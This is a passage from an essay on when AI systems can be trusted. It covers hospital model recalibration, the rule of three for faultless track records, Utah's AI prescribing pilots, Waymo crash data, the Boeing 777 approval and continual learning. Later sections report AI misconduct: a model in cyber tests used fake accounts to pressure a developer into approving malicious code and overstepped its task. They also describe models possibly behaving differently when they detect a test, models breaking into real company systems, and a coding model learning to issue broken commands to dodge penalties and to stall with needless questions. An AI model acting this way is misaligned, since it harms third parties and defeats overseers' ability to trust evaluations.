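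A clearer case of local miscalibration comes from surgery to repair a bulge in the main artery of the abdomen. In *A clinical-deep learning model for prolonged length of stay*, Hu, Bai and colleagues (2026) predicted which patients would stay in hospital for more than 12 days after a repair made from inside the artery. They built their model on 556 patients at one hospital in Guangxi, China, using five facts about each patient, such as age and the bulge's width, and two features a neural network extracted from scans. They then tested it on 232 patients at a second hospital.

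The model ranked patients almost as well at the second hospital (AUC 0.958) as at the first (0.971), but the risks it predicted at the second hospital were much too low. The calibration intercept was 1.63, which means the predicted odds needed multiplying by about five. A patient with a predicted risk of 20% had an actual risk of more than 50%. The calibration slope was 0.86, close enough to 1 that the difference could be due to chance.

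A threshold of 30% caught 91% of the patients who went on to have long stays at the first hospital, but 73% at the second.

The second hospital did have a higher base rate, with about 35% of its patients staying more than 12 days, compared with 21% at the first. By the odds formula, however, that difference would only about double the odds. The rest must come from something else, and it can't be age, because the second hospital's patients were slightly younger. Hu and colleagues suggest that the hospitals may have different discharge rules and care routines. A small difference in routine could have a large effect, because the typical stay at the second hospital was 12 days, right at the cut-off. If the hospital sent everyone home a day later, many more patients would pass the cut-off even though they were no sicker.

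The ranking may have been less accurate for women at the second hospital, where their AUC was 0.859, compared with 0.974 at the first, although the second group included only 32 women. Hu and colleagues plan to collect 50 to 100 cases at each new hospital and adjust only the intercept. If a third of those patients have long stays, each hospital would have roughly 17 to 33 long stays to work from, enough to correct a fivefold error in the odds but not to measure small errors.

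### What broad data can supply

A large amount of data from elsewhere can be a better starting point than a small amount from the site itself. Elayan, Broomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Validation of a prognostic model for chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD)*, studied a model that predicts whether people newly diagnosed with this lung disease will die within five years. They fitted it to 55,593 patients in England diagnosed from 2004 to 2012, then applied it to patients diagnosed over the next two years or so. To test it on a region, they refitted it without that region's patients.

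The AUC stayed at about 0.79 or 0.80 throughout, but calibration varied. Across England, the model predicted that 76% of the later patients would survive for five years, and 79% did. In London, it predicted 75% and 81% survived. In the North East, the prediction was almost exactly right. Adjusting the intercept removed nearly all of the average error.

Elayan and colleagues also built a new model for the North East using only its 235 recent patients. Its AUC was about 0.73, compared with 0.79 for the model built on 53,728 older cases from other regions, and its calibration slope was only 0.29, which means its predicted risks were far too extreme. The local patients helped correct the overall level of risk, but were too few to show how age, smoking and lung function affect survival.

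Some of the drift over time was also predictable from old records. When Elayan and colleagues adjusted the model to the most recent patients in the original data, its error for later patients fell from 3.0 percentage points to less than one. They caution that the improvement could partly be luck.

Broad pretraining could extend the same division of labour. A general language model can learn which signs point to sepsis and that university hospitals tend to see sicker patients. It might also learn typical rates. It could, for example, assume that 4% of patients at any American hospital have sepsis. If only the base rate differed, its odds would then be wrong by a factor of less than two at each of the four systems that Wong and colleagues studied. A patient given a 20% risk would have a true risk of between about 12% and 31%. That might be accurate enough to decide whom to examine first, but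 not to decide who gets a treatment with serious side effects.

The exact rate would still have to come from the hospital. A model with access to the hospital's records could count past cases and apply the odds formula. If there were enough cases, it could estimate an intercept and slope. This would be quick and wouldn't require changing the model's weights.

Hospital records differ from published medicine in other ways too. *Do We Still Need Clinical Language Models?* (2023) compared general models with models trained on clinical notes. The clinical models did better than general models trained with a similar amount of computing. A model trained on medical research papers also failed to beat much smaller clinical models, which suggests that knowing medicine isn't the same as being able to read a doctor's notes. But a larger general model did about as well as a smaller clinical one, so size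 could partly make up for a lack of clinical text. Models have changed a lot since then, and the paper tested how well they read notes, not whether their probabilities fitted a particular hospital. Even a general model that reads notes well would still need a hospital's outcomes to fit its risk estimates to the patients there.

### Local differences have causes

Swaminathan, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Against reflexive recalibration*, object to adjusting a model to each site without asking why its risk estimates are wrong there. They imagine a model for predicting whether cancer will return after surgery that works at Hospital A but not at Hospital B, because the two hospitals' pathologists grade tumours differently. Researchers at Hospital B recalibrate it until its estimates look right. But if Hospital B is about to adopt Hospital A's way of grading, the recalibrated model will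 soon be wrong where the original would have been right. If both ways of grading are common, other hospitals should choose the version that matches how their own pathologists grade, regardless of location.

In this view, what looks like local knowledge is often general knowledge about causes. One real example concerns family history in models of prostate cancer. Research studies record nearly every affected relative, including a distant one with a mild cancer in old age. Ordinary medical notes tend to include only striking cases, such as a brother who died young, so a family history in those notes is a stronger warning. Someone who understands this can adjust a model for any clinic that uses ordinary notes, without waiting for its patients to develop cancer.

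Swaminathan and colleagues also doubt that "local" has a clear meaning. Patients in London may differ more from those in the north-east of England than from those in Paris. About 5,000 American hospitals have intensive care units, many with fewer than five beds, so studying a sepsis model separately at each would cost too much and take too long.

The Epic tool supports their case. Michigan could have recalibrated the first version to match the hospital's sepsis rate. The results would have looked better, but the tool would still have been no use before doctors suspected sepsis. Recalibration would also have made it harder to notice that the tool depended on doctors' own decisions.

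If Swaminathan and colleagues are right, broad pretraining can replace more local experience than the waiting-time calculation suggests. A hospital could tell a general model how its pathologists grade tumours, and the model could work out which risk estimates to change. Part of local calibration would then become declarative knowledge, which the hospital could write down in a memo.

Knowing a cause doesn't always reveal how large its effect is. If the aortic model were given a memo saying that the second hospital discharges patients later, it could infer that its risk estimates were too low. It couldn't infer that the odds were too low by a factor of five without data from that hospital or one with similar habits. Most of Swaminathan and colleagues' examples are also explanations that researchers offered after finding the miscalibration. The evidence would be more convincing if someone named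 the cause and predicted the size of the error before seeing any outcomes.

Swaminathan and colleagues accept recalibration once researchers have looked into the causes, and they acknowledge that a full explanation may be out of reach. It makes sense for a hospital with plenty of past outcomes to both investigate the causes and recalibrate. A hospital with few outcomes has to rely more on knowledge of causes, which is where a general model trained on a wide range of text could help most.

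### When a system changes its own cases

Past records describe patients whom the hospital treated without the new system. Once staff act on the system's predictions, outcomes may change in ways the old records don't show.

Suppose a model correctly gives each of 100 patients a 40% risk of sepsis, and the hospital alerts doctors whenever the risk is above 30%. The doctors treat these patients early and prevent half of the cases, so only 20 patients develop sepsis. The model now seems to have overestimated the risk by a factor of two. If the hospital recalibrates it on these results, the model will give similar patients a risk of 20%, the alerts will stop, and 40 of the next 100 will develop sepsis.

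Alerts can also make a model look better than it is. Wong and colleagues used a definition of sepsis that counts a patient as having a suspected infection only if a doctor has ordered a culture and given antibiotics. If an alert prompts a doctor to do both for a patient whose organs are failing for some other reason, the records will show a case of sepsis, and the alert will count as correct. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this may have inflated their results.

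They also give two reasons to think the effect was small. Sepsis rates at the four health systems stayed close to their earlier levels after the new version arrived, and staff had already been receiving alerts from the old one. Replacing one alert with another probably changes doctors' behaviour less than introducing alerts for the first time. This evidence therefore doesn't show how large the effect would be at a hospital that had never used such a tool, or with an AI system that ordered the tests itself.

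Shadow running can't measure this effect, because nobody acts on the predictions. A hospital could withhold alerts at random from some patients and compare their outcomes with those of the rest. This would show the patients' risk without alerts and how much the alerts helped, but the test requires real cases, and doctors may object to withholding a warning they believe in. Wong and colleagues would have liked to run both versions silently at the same time, but couldn't because the health systems relied on the alerts for patient care.

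The causal argument still applies to some of what a hospital learns this way. If doctors at one hospital ignore alerts after too many false alarms, doctors at others will probably do the same, and the next hospital can plan for it. A general model may predict this from what researchers have written about older alarms. But some hospital has to be the first to use a new kind of system, and staff may respond more strongly in some places than in others, just as drivers may treat a driverless taxi differently in each new city. The data a hospital needs to calibrate for these effects don't exist until it starts using the system.

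## Earned trust: when a track record justifies reliance

An AI system can know a hospital's rules, do its work well and judge local risks correctly before anyone at the hospital has grounds to believe it. Someone still has to decide whether the system may prescribe a drug without a doctor's signature. The more harm a mistake would do, the rarer mistakes have to be, and measuring how often rare mistakes happen takes many cases.

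### Reliable, relied on and justifiably relied on

A kitchen clock that keeps good time is reliable even if nobody looks at it. A family relies on a clock when they plan their mornings by it, even if it runs ten minutes slow. They are justified in relying on it if they have good evidence that the clock is accurate, such as a year of mornings when it agreed with the radio. Justified reliance can still end badly, because the clock may stop tonight. A family that never checks its clock relies on it without justification, even if the clock happens to be right for years.

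The philosopher Annette Baier argued in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986) that trusting someone means depending on their goodwill as well as relying on them. Immanuel Kant's neighbours could set their clocks by his daily walk, but if he had slept in one day, he would have disappointed them without betraying them. A hospital doesn't have to settle whether an AI system can have goodwill, because earned trust requires only justified reliance. But if a system might act against its users' interests, users need evidence about how it tends to behave as well as how competent it is.

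The philosopher Onora O'Neill thinks people should trust those who deserve it and not those who don't, and that to do so they need evidence they can assess for themselves. She objects to the common aim of increasing trust, because people who trust a fraudster already trust too much.

In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), Alvin Goldman asks how a non-expert can choose between two experts who disagree. The non-expert can look at the experts' arguments, qualifications, possible biases and track records, and at what other experts think. Goldman suggests that track records may be the best evidence. For example, someone who can't follow an astronomer's calculations can still see whether an eclipse she predicted happens.

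A medical decision is often harder to check than an eclipse prediction. Anyone can see whether a patient recovered, but it may take another doctor to judge whether the treatment was right. Many records of medical AI therefore show how often the system agreed with doctors rather than how its patients fared. If the system and the doctors share a mistaken belief, such a record will count the resulting errors as successes.

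### What a faultless run can show

*Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor* (Sunil, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Utah began a one-year pilot in which an AI system from Nolla Health writes initial prescriptions for acne. The system can choose only from a short list of skin treatments. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes three stages of oversight. A doctor approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after they are made for patients up to the 500th, and then checks a weekly sample.

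Suppose each of the first 100 patients gets one prescription and the doctor finds nothing wrong with any of them. To see what this shows, let p be the chance that a prescription is wrong, and assume that p is the same for every patient and that one error doesn't make another more likely. The chance of n correct prescriptions in a row is then (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a faultless run would have only a 5% chance of happening:

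(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is very close to −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

By the statistical rule of three, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is about 3% after 100 prescriptions without a mistake, and about 0.6% after 500. A system that got one prescription in 33 wrong would still have about a one in twenty chance of getting through the first 100 without a mistake.

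The true rate could be far below the bound, or zero. But if it were 0.6% and the system then treated 100,000 people, 600 of them would get a wrong prescription. Utah might reasonably accept that bound for acne creams, where most errors would cause a rash or do nothing, but the same bound would be alarming for a blood thinner.

The calculation also assumes that the doctor spots every error. If the doctor notices only half of them, both bounds double, to about 6% and 1.2%. Each error the doctor does find also raises the bound. With one error in 500 prescriptions, the 3 in the formula becomes 4.7 and the bound rises to just under 1%.

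An earlier Utah pilot lets a different AI system renew existing prescriptions. Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* explains that a doctor must check the first 250 renewals for each class of drug, and reviewers then check a random sample of about 10%. If the first 250 are faultless, the upper bound for that class is 1.2%. After that, evidence accumulates about ten times more slowly, because it takes about 2,500 renewals to get another 250 checks.

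In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board signed a letter of concern about that pilot, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). The reported incidents posed at most a minor-to-moderate risk to patients, according to the law firm Hooper Lundy. This is more reassuring the more renewals the pilot has handled. If there were no serious incidents in 500 renewals, the true rate could still be about one in 170, whereas if there were none in 50,000, even a rate of one in 15,000 would be unlikely.

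People who use AI at work build up similar records of their own. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice* (2026) reports that new users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, let it act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions. Users with around 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the tool more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users, so they seem to have moved from approving every action to watching and stepping in.

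Some of this reliance is probably justified, because a programmer can see whether the code works. But people who had bad experiences may have stopped using the tool, which would make the remaining users look more trusting. And 750 sessions without a disaster, such as the loss of an important database, only put an upper bound of 0.4% on the chance of a disaster in each session. That evidence alone can't rule out as many as three disasters in another 750 sessions.

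### Driverless cars and the miles they need

*Driving to Safety* (2016), a RAND Corporation study by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock, addresses the same problem for driverless cars. Human drivers in the United States were causing about 1.09 deaths for every 100 million miles. By the same rule of three, driverless cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that they were no worse. A fleet of 100 test cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

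Stronger claims take many more miles. The table gives Kalra and Paddock's estimates, with injuries alongside deaths.

| Aim | Miles needed for deaths | Miles needed for injuries |
|---|---|---|
| Show that the cars are no worse than human drivers, if no deaths or injuries occur | 275 million | 3.9 million |
| Estimate the cars' rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million |
| Show that the cars are better, if their true rate is 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million |

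The test fleet would need 500 years to reach the last target for deaths. The targets for injuries require far fewer miles because injuries happen about 70 times as often as deaths.

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's driverless taxis had driven about 271 million miles, according to Waymo, which is farther than any test fleet could drive. Over the same distance in the same areas, the average human driver would have had about 58 crashes that caused a serious injury or death. The taxis had about three, a reduction of 95%. The low count could be partly luck, but three crashes would be unlikely if the true rate were above about eight over that distance, which would still be a reduction of more than 85%. Waymo also counts 841 fewer crashes involving any injury (Loupia, 2026, *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*).

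The evidence on deaths is much thinner. Waymo's taxis had driven 220 million miles by the end of March (Waymo, 2026). They were adding about 50 million miles a quarter, so they probably reached 275 million in early July. But the 275-million-mile target applies only if nobody dies. In January 2025, a speeding car hit a line of stopped vehicles in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo taxi, and one person was killed. Waymo's comparisons include crashes regardless of fault, so this death counts and raises the target to about 435 million miles.

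At 50 million miles a quarter, the taxis would need more than 50 years to reach the 11 billion miles needed to show that they are safer than human drivers, if they cause 20% fewer deaths. A larger improvement would take much less evidence to establish. If they cause 80% fewer deaths, about 580 million miles would probably be enough, and they could reach that around the end of 2027.

Other evidence also suggests that the taxis are safer, but by a smaller margin. An Insurance Institute for Highway Safety study of about 50 million of their miles found 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). The results were less favourable in Austin (Carscoops, *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin*, 2026), so a good record across several cities doesn't guarantee a good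 one in each.

The miles also represent only some kinds of driving. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) note that the taxis drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that nearly half of the taxis' miles in California are driven without a passenger. A car with a human driver always has at least one person in it who could be hurt, so some of the reduction in injuries may come from taxis being empty. Empty taxis probably don't explain most of the reduction, because crashes in which an airbag went off in any vehicle also fell by 82%.

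A spotless record can be too short to justify reliance. In September 2025, Waymo's taxis had no reportable crashes in Atlanta, but they had driven too few miles there for the company's *Safety Impact Data Hub Release Notes* (2025) to compare them with human drivers. Waymo added Atlanta to its analysis in June 2026.

How much evidence is enough also depends on what people compare the system with. Schneier on Security's *AI vs. Human Drivers* describes a neurosurgeon who wants driverless cars to spread quickly, because doctors stop a drug trial early when the benefit is overwhelming. It also quotes a critic who says that regulators would have halted any drug trial with as many deaths as driverless cars have caused. But people also die in trials of good cancer drugs, so regulators compare the death rate of patients who get the drug with that of patients who don't. For driverless cars, the comparison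 group is people driving themselves.

Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers can't simply drive their way to proof of safety before release, and need other ways to demonstrate it.

### Evidence that can shorten the wait

Bayes' rule, used earlier to correct risks for a new base rate, can also combine a short track record with other evidence. Suppose a hospital's prescribing system makes an error in 0.1% of cases and its supplier releases an upgrade. The upgrade might have the same error rate, or it might contain a fault that raises the rate to 3%. The hospital might put the chance of a fault at 10% if it knows the supplier tested the upgrade thoroughly, or at 50% if it knows nothing about the tests.

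Each correct prescription multiplies the odds that the system is faulty by 0.97/0.999, because a faulty system would get it right slightly less often. After 100 correct prescriptions, the odds fall to about 5% of their starting value. The chance of a fault is then about 0.6% for the first hospital and 5% for the second. The second hospital needs about 175 correct prescriptions to become as confident as the first is after 100, so knowing about the tests reduced the number needed by about 75.

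One error changes the estimated chance of a fault much more than one success does. If one of the first hospital's 100 prescriptions had been wrong, that chance would have risen to about 15% instead of falling to 0.6%. Relying on prior evidence is risky because people may overrate it. If the hospital were certain from the start that the upgrade had no fault, no number of errors would change its estimate.

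Shadow running gives something close to a track record without putting patients at risk. A hospital with 1,000 suitable cases a week could compare the system's decisions with its doctors' for three weeks, and 3,000 faultless decisions would lower the upper bound on its error rate to 0.1%. But if the system recommends one drug and the doctor prescribes another, the hospital sees only the outcome of the doctor's choice. In driving, the comparison stops being valid within seconds. If the software would have braked and the human driver didn't, everything recorded afterwards comes from a situation the software would not have been in.

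Some decisions have to be made without even a short trial. An airline can't risk failures over the ocean to learn whether a new aircraft is safe there, so aviation regulators have had to decide what evidence could replace years in service.

### The Boeing 777's early approval

A plane with two engines has to be able to reach an airport if one engine stops, so regulators limit how far it may fly from the nearest airport. By the early 1990s, an airline usually had to fly a new type of plane without trouble for a year before it could use it on routes where the nearest airport was up to two hours away with one engine working. The airline usually needed another year before it could fly routes up to three hours from an airport, which let it cross most of the world's oceans.

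Boeing wanted its new 777 to fly such routes from the start. On 30 May 1995, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approved 777s with Pratt & Whitney engines to fly up to three hours from a suitable airport. United Airlines carried the 777's first passengers eight days later, on a flight across the Atlantic.

For the 777, the FAA set special conditions that replaced the usual record with other evidence. Boeing had to examine the failures of its earlier planes and show how the new design prevented them. Pratt & Whitney ran an engine through 3,000 simulated flights on the ground, with its rotating parts deliberately unbalanced to shake it harder than normal. Boeing then flew a 777 on 1,000 test flights in conditions close to airline service, and had to find the cause of every problem.

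The test flights alone could not have proved the engine reliable enough. For three-hour routes, the FAA wanted no more than one engine shutdown in every 50,000 hours of running. By the rule of three, showing this directly would take 150,000 engine hours without a shutdown. Even if the 1,000 flights had averaged three hours each, the two engines would have run for only 6,000 hours in total. Without a shutdown, that would show only that the rate was no higher than one in 2,000 hours. The tests were convincing because engineers understood how engines wear out and could speed up the wear. The new engine also belonged to a family that had already flown for years on other planes.

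Europe's Joint Aviation Authorities at first allowed the same plane only two hours. Airlines under their rules had to complete a year of trouble-free service before flying the three-hour routes. The two regulators had much the same facts, so they must have disagreed about how much service experience the tests could replace.

Later events partly support the more cautious view. British Airways flew 777s with a different engine, made by General Electric, and in 1997 it temporarily took them off its transatlantic routes because bearings in the engines' gearboxes were wearing out. This shows that a good record with one engine can't simply be assumed to apply to a plane with another, and that some faults take more than a year to appear. It doesn't show that the FAA was wrong, because the American approval was for another engine.

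AI developers can copy parts of this approach by studying old failures, running the system on deliberately difficult cases and investigating every error. But nobody understands a language model as well as engineers understand a bearing, so it's harder to know which tests would reproduce years of use. Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that AI safety has no settled methods for measuring whether powerful systems might try to undermine human control. She adds that a developer's training may just have taught a model to do well on the tests.

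### New versions and systems that keep learning

Developers replace AI models far more often than airlines replace engines. If each version's track record starts from zero, it may never become long enough to be useful. If Waymo released substantially new driving software every quarter, each version would drive about 50 million miles. That would be enough to show a large reduction in serious injuries, but far short of the 275 million needed to draw any conclusion about deaths.

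An older version's track record keeps some of its value if the newer version is similar, but it is hard to judge how similar they are. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, for example, covers only Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models, and states that its conclusions don't apply to the later Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic had earlier argued that one of its risk assessments also applied to future models within a stated range, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025).

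Another option is to judge the supplier as well as the model. For the risk that models pursue aims their developers didn't intend, METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) describes regular assessments of a whole company as much more promising than assessing one model when it goes public. A supplier's upgrades also form a track record, but a short one. If its last 20 upgrades all went well, the upper bound on the chance that the next one causes trouble is still about 14%.

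A system that keeps learning after release can change without an upgrade. *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, by Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, distinguishes three ways this happens. A model may adapt to what a user tells it within one conversation, save notes that affect later conversations, or change its own weights. Many chatbots already save notes about their users.

Two identical copies of such a system can come to behave differently after deployment. One hospital's copy may pick up good habits from careful doctors, while another's learns to skip a question that hurried staff never answer. The hospitals can then no longer pool their records as if the records described one system. Pacchiardi and colleagues imagine a medical system that learns from sympathetic conversations and becomes worse at reasoning about patients' privacy. Tests at release would miss this decline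 because it happens afterward.

They propose running copies of a system through many possible histories of use before release, to find out what it could turn into, and then monitoring the real system for signs of trouble. They acknowledge that its development may still be hard to predict, because what a system does affects what users do next, which affects what it learns. A hospital could avoid much of this problem by letting the system learn only at set times and repeating its tests after each change. The system would learn more slowly, but the hospital would know which version of the system the track record applied to.

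### Copies that fail together

A thousand identical copies of a model can build up a track record a thousand times as fast as a single copy, but they all share the same faults.

Goldman made a similar point about experts. If a hundred followers repeat whatever a guru says, their agreement adds no evidence for his opinion, because they would have agreed whether he was right or wrong. Likewise, if ten copies of a model approve a prescription, a doctor learns almost nothing new from the tenth approval. A second opinion from a person or a differently trained model is worth more.

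Pooling records across copies of a model works well for estimating the average error rate. If each copy treats different patients, 10,000 cases spread over a thousand copies are as informative about the average as 10,000 cases from one. But the pooled record provides little information about events that affect every copy at once. One doctor's mistaken belief harms only her own patients, whereas a fault in a widely used model could harm patients in hundreds of hospitals on the same day.

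Waymo's taxis met this problem in San Francisco in December 2025, when a power cut put out traffic lights across much of the city. The taxis could treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes asked staff at a remote centre to confirm what they saw. So many asked at once that answers were delayed, and some taxis stood in the road and blocked traffic. Millions of miles of driving past the occasional broken light had not revealed this problem, because the taxis had not all needed help at the same time. The relevant track record for such an event is the number of citywide power cuts the fleet has been through, not the number of miles it has driven.

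### Easy cases and behaviour under observation

Records also mislead when future cases are harder than past ones. Suppose a hospital's AI system handles the easiest 95% of patients, with an error rate of 0.1%, and refers the rest to doctors. The system would make errors with 10% of those harder patients if it treated them. After several years of excellent results, the hospital stops the referrals to save money. The system has not changed, but its overall error rate rises to about 0.6%, six times the old rate, because it now treats the harder patients too. Its earlier record was accurate only for the easier ones.

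A record of harmless behaviour may be misleading for a similar reason if the system had no real chance to do harm. Anthropic argued in its August 2026 *Risk Report* that its models were unlikely to be seriously misaligned, meaning unlikely to pursue dangerous aims that Anthropic hadn't intended. Part of its case was experience with earlier models. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a post on the forum LessWrong, explains that Anthropic trained its new models in similar ways to the old ones and had seen no severe, widespread misalignment in those. The post points out that this reasoning also assumes that a model couldn't have misbehaved without Anthropic noticing.

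In METR's October *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low as of July. But they thought so mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause one, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

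If they are right, the lack of a catastrophe so far is good evidence about those models but poor evidence about much more capable ones. Anthropic itself lists as a limitation of its report that models' abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as they grow.

It also lists the possibility that models recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. Machines have behaved differently under test before. Volkswagen programmed millions of diesel cars to detect an emissions test and clean up their exhaust during it, and on the road some of them emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. A language model can behave differently under test without being programmed to, because it has read a great deal about how people test AI and may recognise a test from its wording.

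When the UK's AI Security Institute tested the hacking abilities of Claude Mythos 5, the model went beyond the task in ways that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In one case, it used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code. Newer models behaved better, but Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether this was because of improved training or because the models detected that they were being tested, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). The good test results justify more reliance on the newer models if training caused the improvement, but very little if the models were responding to the test.

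Test results can also make a model look worse than it would be in ordinary use. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four other cases in which Claude models broke into real companies' systems. Anthropic's testing partner had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but had connected them to the internet by mistake. A model that thinks its targets are imaginary may take risks that it wouldn't take with real ones. This is only limited reassurance, because a model could also mistake a real hospital's systems for a simulation.

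Checking real use would avoid some of these problems, provided that the model can't detect which cases reviewers will examine. The random sampling in Utah's renewal pilot meets this condition, but the doctor's review of the first 250 renewals doesn't if the system can detect that it is still in that stage. The difference probably doesn't matter for a narrow tool that only renews prescriptions, but it could matter for a general model that can read its own instructions.

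Even an honest record justifies reliance only for people who can see it. The October review drew on Anthropic's internal version of the risk report, and examples missing from the public version led Jurkovic and colleagues to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic had the right to redact their review but didn't. The following month, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to METR, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and said that it did so to avoid helping other developers.

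Outsiders could still be justified in accepting METR's conclusion, just as patients can rely on a surgeon because the hospital has checked her files. They would be relying on METR's record and independence. Cotra thinks this isn't enough when the science is so young, because researchers can't develop good safety standards if they can't see the evidence behind somebody's judgement. A hospital would face the same choice if a supplier offered an auditor's letter instead of its error logs.

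### How pretraining changes the length of the record

A newly deployed model has no track record, however good its pretraining, because it has not yet treated any patients. Pretraining can still change how many cases people need to see before they are justified in relying on the model.

A more skilled system is more likely to pass a trial. Suppose a hospital requires 300 faultless cases, which would put the upper bound on the error rate at 1%. A system with a true error rate of 0.5% meets the hospital's standard, but it has only a 22% chance of completing 300 cases without an error. With an error rate of 0.1%, the chance is 74%. If broad pretraining brings a system's error rate well below what the hospital requires, the first trial will usually show this, whereas a system that only just meets the standard may need several thousand cases to prove it. Similarly, Waymo's taxis need fewer miles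 to show that they are safer than human drivers if the difference is large.

Pretraining can also make it easier to gather prior evidence. A hospital can test a general model on thousands of old cases before using it on patients, and other hospitals can test the identical model on theirs. Good results across all these cases would make a hidden fault less likely and shorten the trial on live patients. However, published cases may have been in the model's training text. The model might then reproduce a memorized diagnosis instead of working it out, and score better than it would on new patients. Hospitals can avoid this problem by testing on unpublished records.

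Broad ability can also lengthen the track record needed to justify reliance. Nolla's system chooses from a short list of acne treatments, so 500 patients cover a fair share of what it will do. A general model might prescribe blood thinners and antidepressants too, and its success with acne would be weak evidence about either. If a hospital wanted separate evidence for 50 kinds of prescribing, with an upper bound of 0.6% on the error rate for each, it would need 25,000 cases without an error. Pretraining would reduce that number only if the hospital had good reason to think skill at one kind of prescribing predicted skill at the others.

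## How fast each kind can be acquired, copied and lost

Running more copies of a model speeds up some kinds of experience enormously and others hardly at all. A thousand hospitals running the same general model could get through 25,000 prescriptions in a day or two, but another hospital couldn't learn from those prescriptions how often its own patients have heart attacks. The kinds also differ in how much remains when the supplier replaces the model.

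| | What sets the pace | Do more copies speed it up? | Does it transfer to another site? | Does it survive a model update? | What can replace live use? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declarative knowledge | Someone noticing a fact and being free to share it | Yes, one discovery serves every copy | General facts do, local ones don't | Yes, if it is in notes or documents | Documents, interviews, tests |
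| Procedural skill | How quickly practice gets reliable feedback | Yes, if the developer trains on all their practice | Mostly, if the work is similar | Usually, though some tasks may get worse | Simulators, worked examples, old records |
| Local calibration | How fast outcomes arrive at the site | No, unless they work at that site | Rarely, though knowledge of causes does | Only after a recheck | Past outcomes from the site |
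| Track record | The number of cases, and how rare the important errors are | Yes, if the copies are alike | Partly, if the cases are alike | As far as the versions are alike | Shadow running, stress tests, records of similar systems |

Skill transfers less well when the new site differs from where the system practised. A robot can practise for millions of steps in one setting and still meet something new when the lighting changes or an object is lighter than expected (NYU CDS, *The CDS Monthly Research Feature*, 2026). The newsletter describes a method that lets a robot's model of its surroundings respond to such surprises while the robot plans.

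### Who learns when the weights stay fixed

*Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a test of whether AI agents improve with experience, offers a compact way to describe where learning is stored. (An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using software tools.) Let θ be the model's weights, s everything its software keeps outside the weights, and e the latest batch of experience. Then

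(θₙ₊₁, sₙ₊₁) = U(θₙ, sₙ, eₙ)

where U is the procedure that does the updating and n counts the updates. If the developer has frozen the weights, θ stays the same and only s can change.

Suppose a doctor corrects a model that has recommended too high a dose for a dialysis patient. Saving the correction in the software's notes takes seconds and is easy to undo, but it helps only the copies of the model that share those notes. If the model instead relies on retrieval from documents that people already maintain, such as the hospital's prescribing guide, it will repeat its mistake until a pharmacist edits the guide, but the edit will also help the staff.

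With periodic retraining, the supplier collects corrections from many hospitals and trains a new version on them. This can improve skill as well as knowledge, and every copy gets the improvement at once. But each hospital has to wait for the new version and then check that nothing else got worse.

Continual updates would change the copy's own weights soon after the correction, so small lessons could build up into skill without anyone having to put them into words. But new lessons may overwrite old ones, copies at different hospitals would drift apart, and earlier safety tests might no longer apply.

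Some designs update only part of the system. According to Transformer, Google's Titans keeps the main model frozen and attaches a small memory network, whose weights change when something surprising happens. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, and his former student Khurram Javed want to go further. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, they argue that the world is too complex for any simulator, so an agent has to keep updating, and that catastrophic forgetting is "totally curable". They have a stake in being right, because they have founded a company to build such agents.

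Periodic retraining can already happen several times a day. Cursor, which makes an AI programming tool, retrains its Composer model on interactions with real users and can release a new version every five hours. It uses live interactions because a computer is much easier to simulate than the person using it. The gains were modest. A summary on daily.dev reports that Composer's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often and that dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. Live feedback also taught the model bad habits, such as issuing broken commands to avoid penalties and asking unnecessary questions to put off risky edits.

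### What continual learning could do by late 2026

A strong model can do well on a series of tasks without learning anything from them. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, separated learning from ability by running each system twice, once with its earlier experience and once without. They then measured

gain = (score with experience − score without) ÷ (maximum score − score without)

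If a system scores 40 out of 100 without experience and 55 with it, its gain is 25%.

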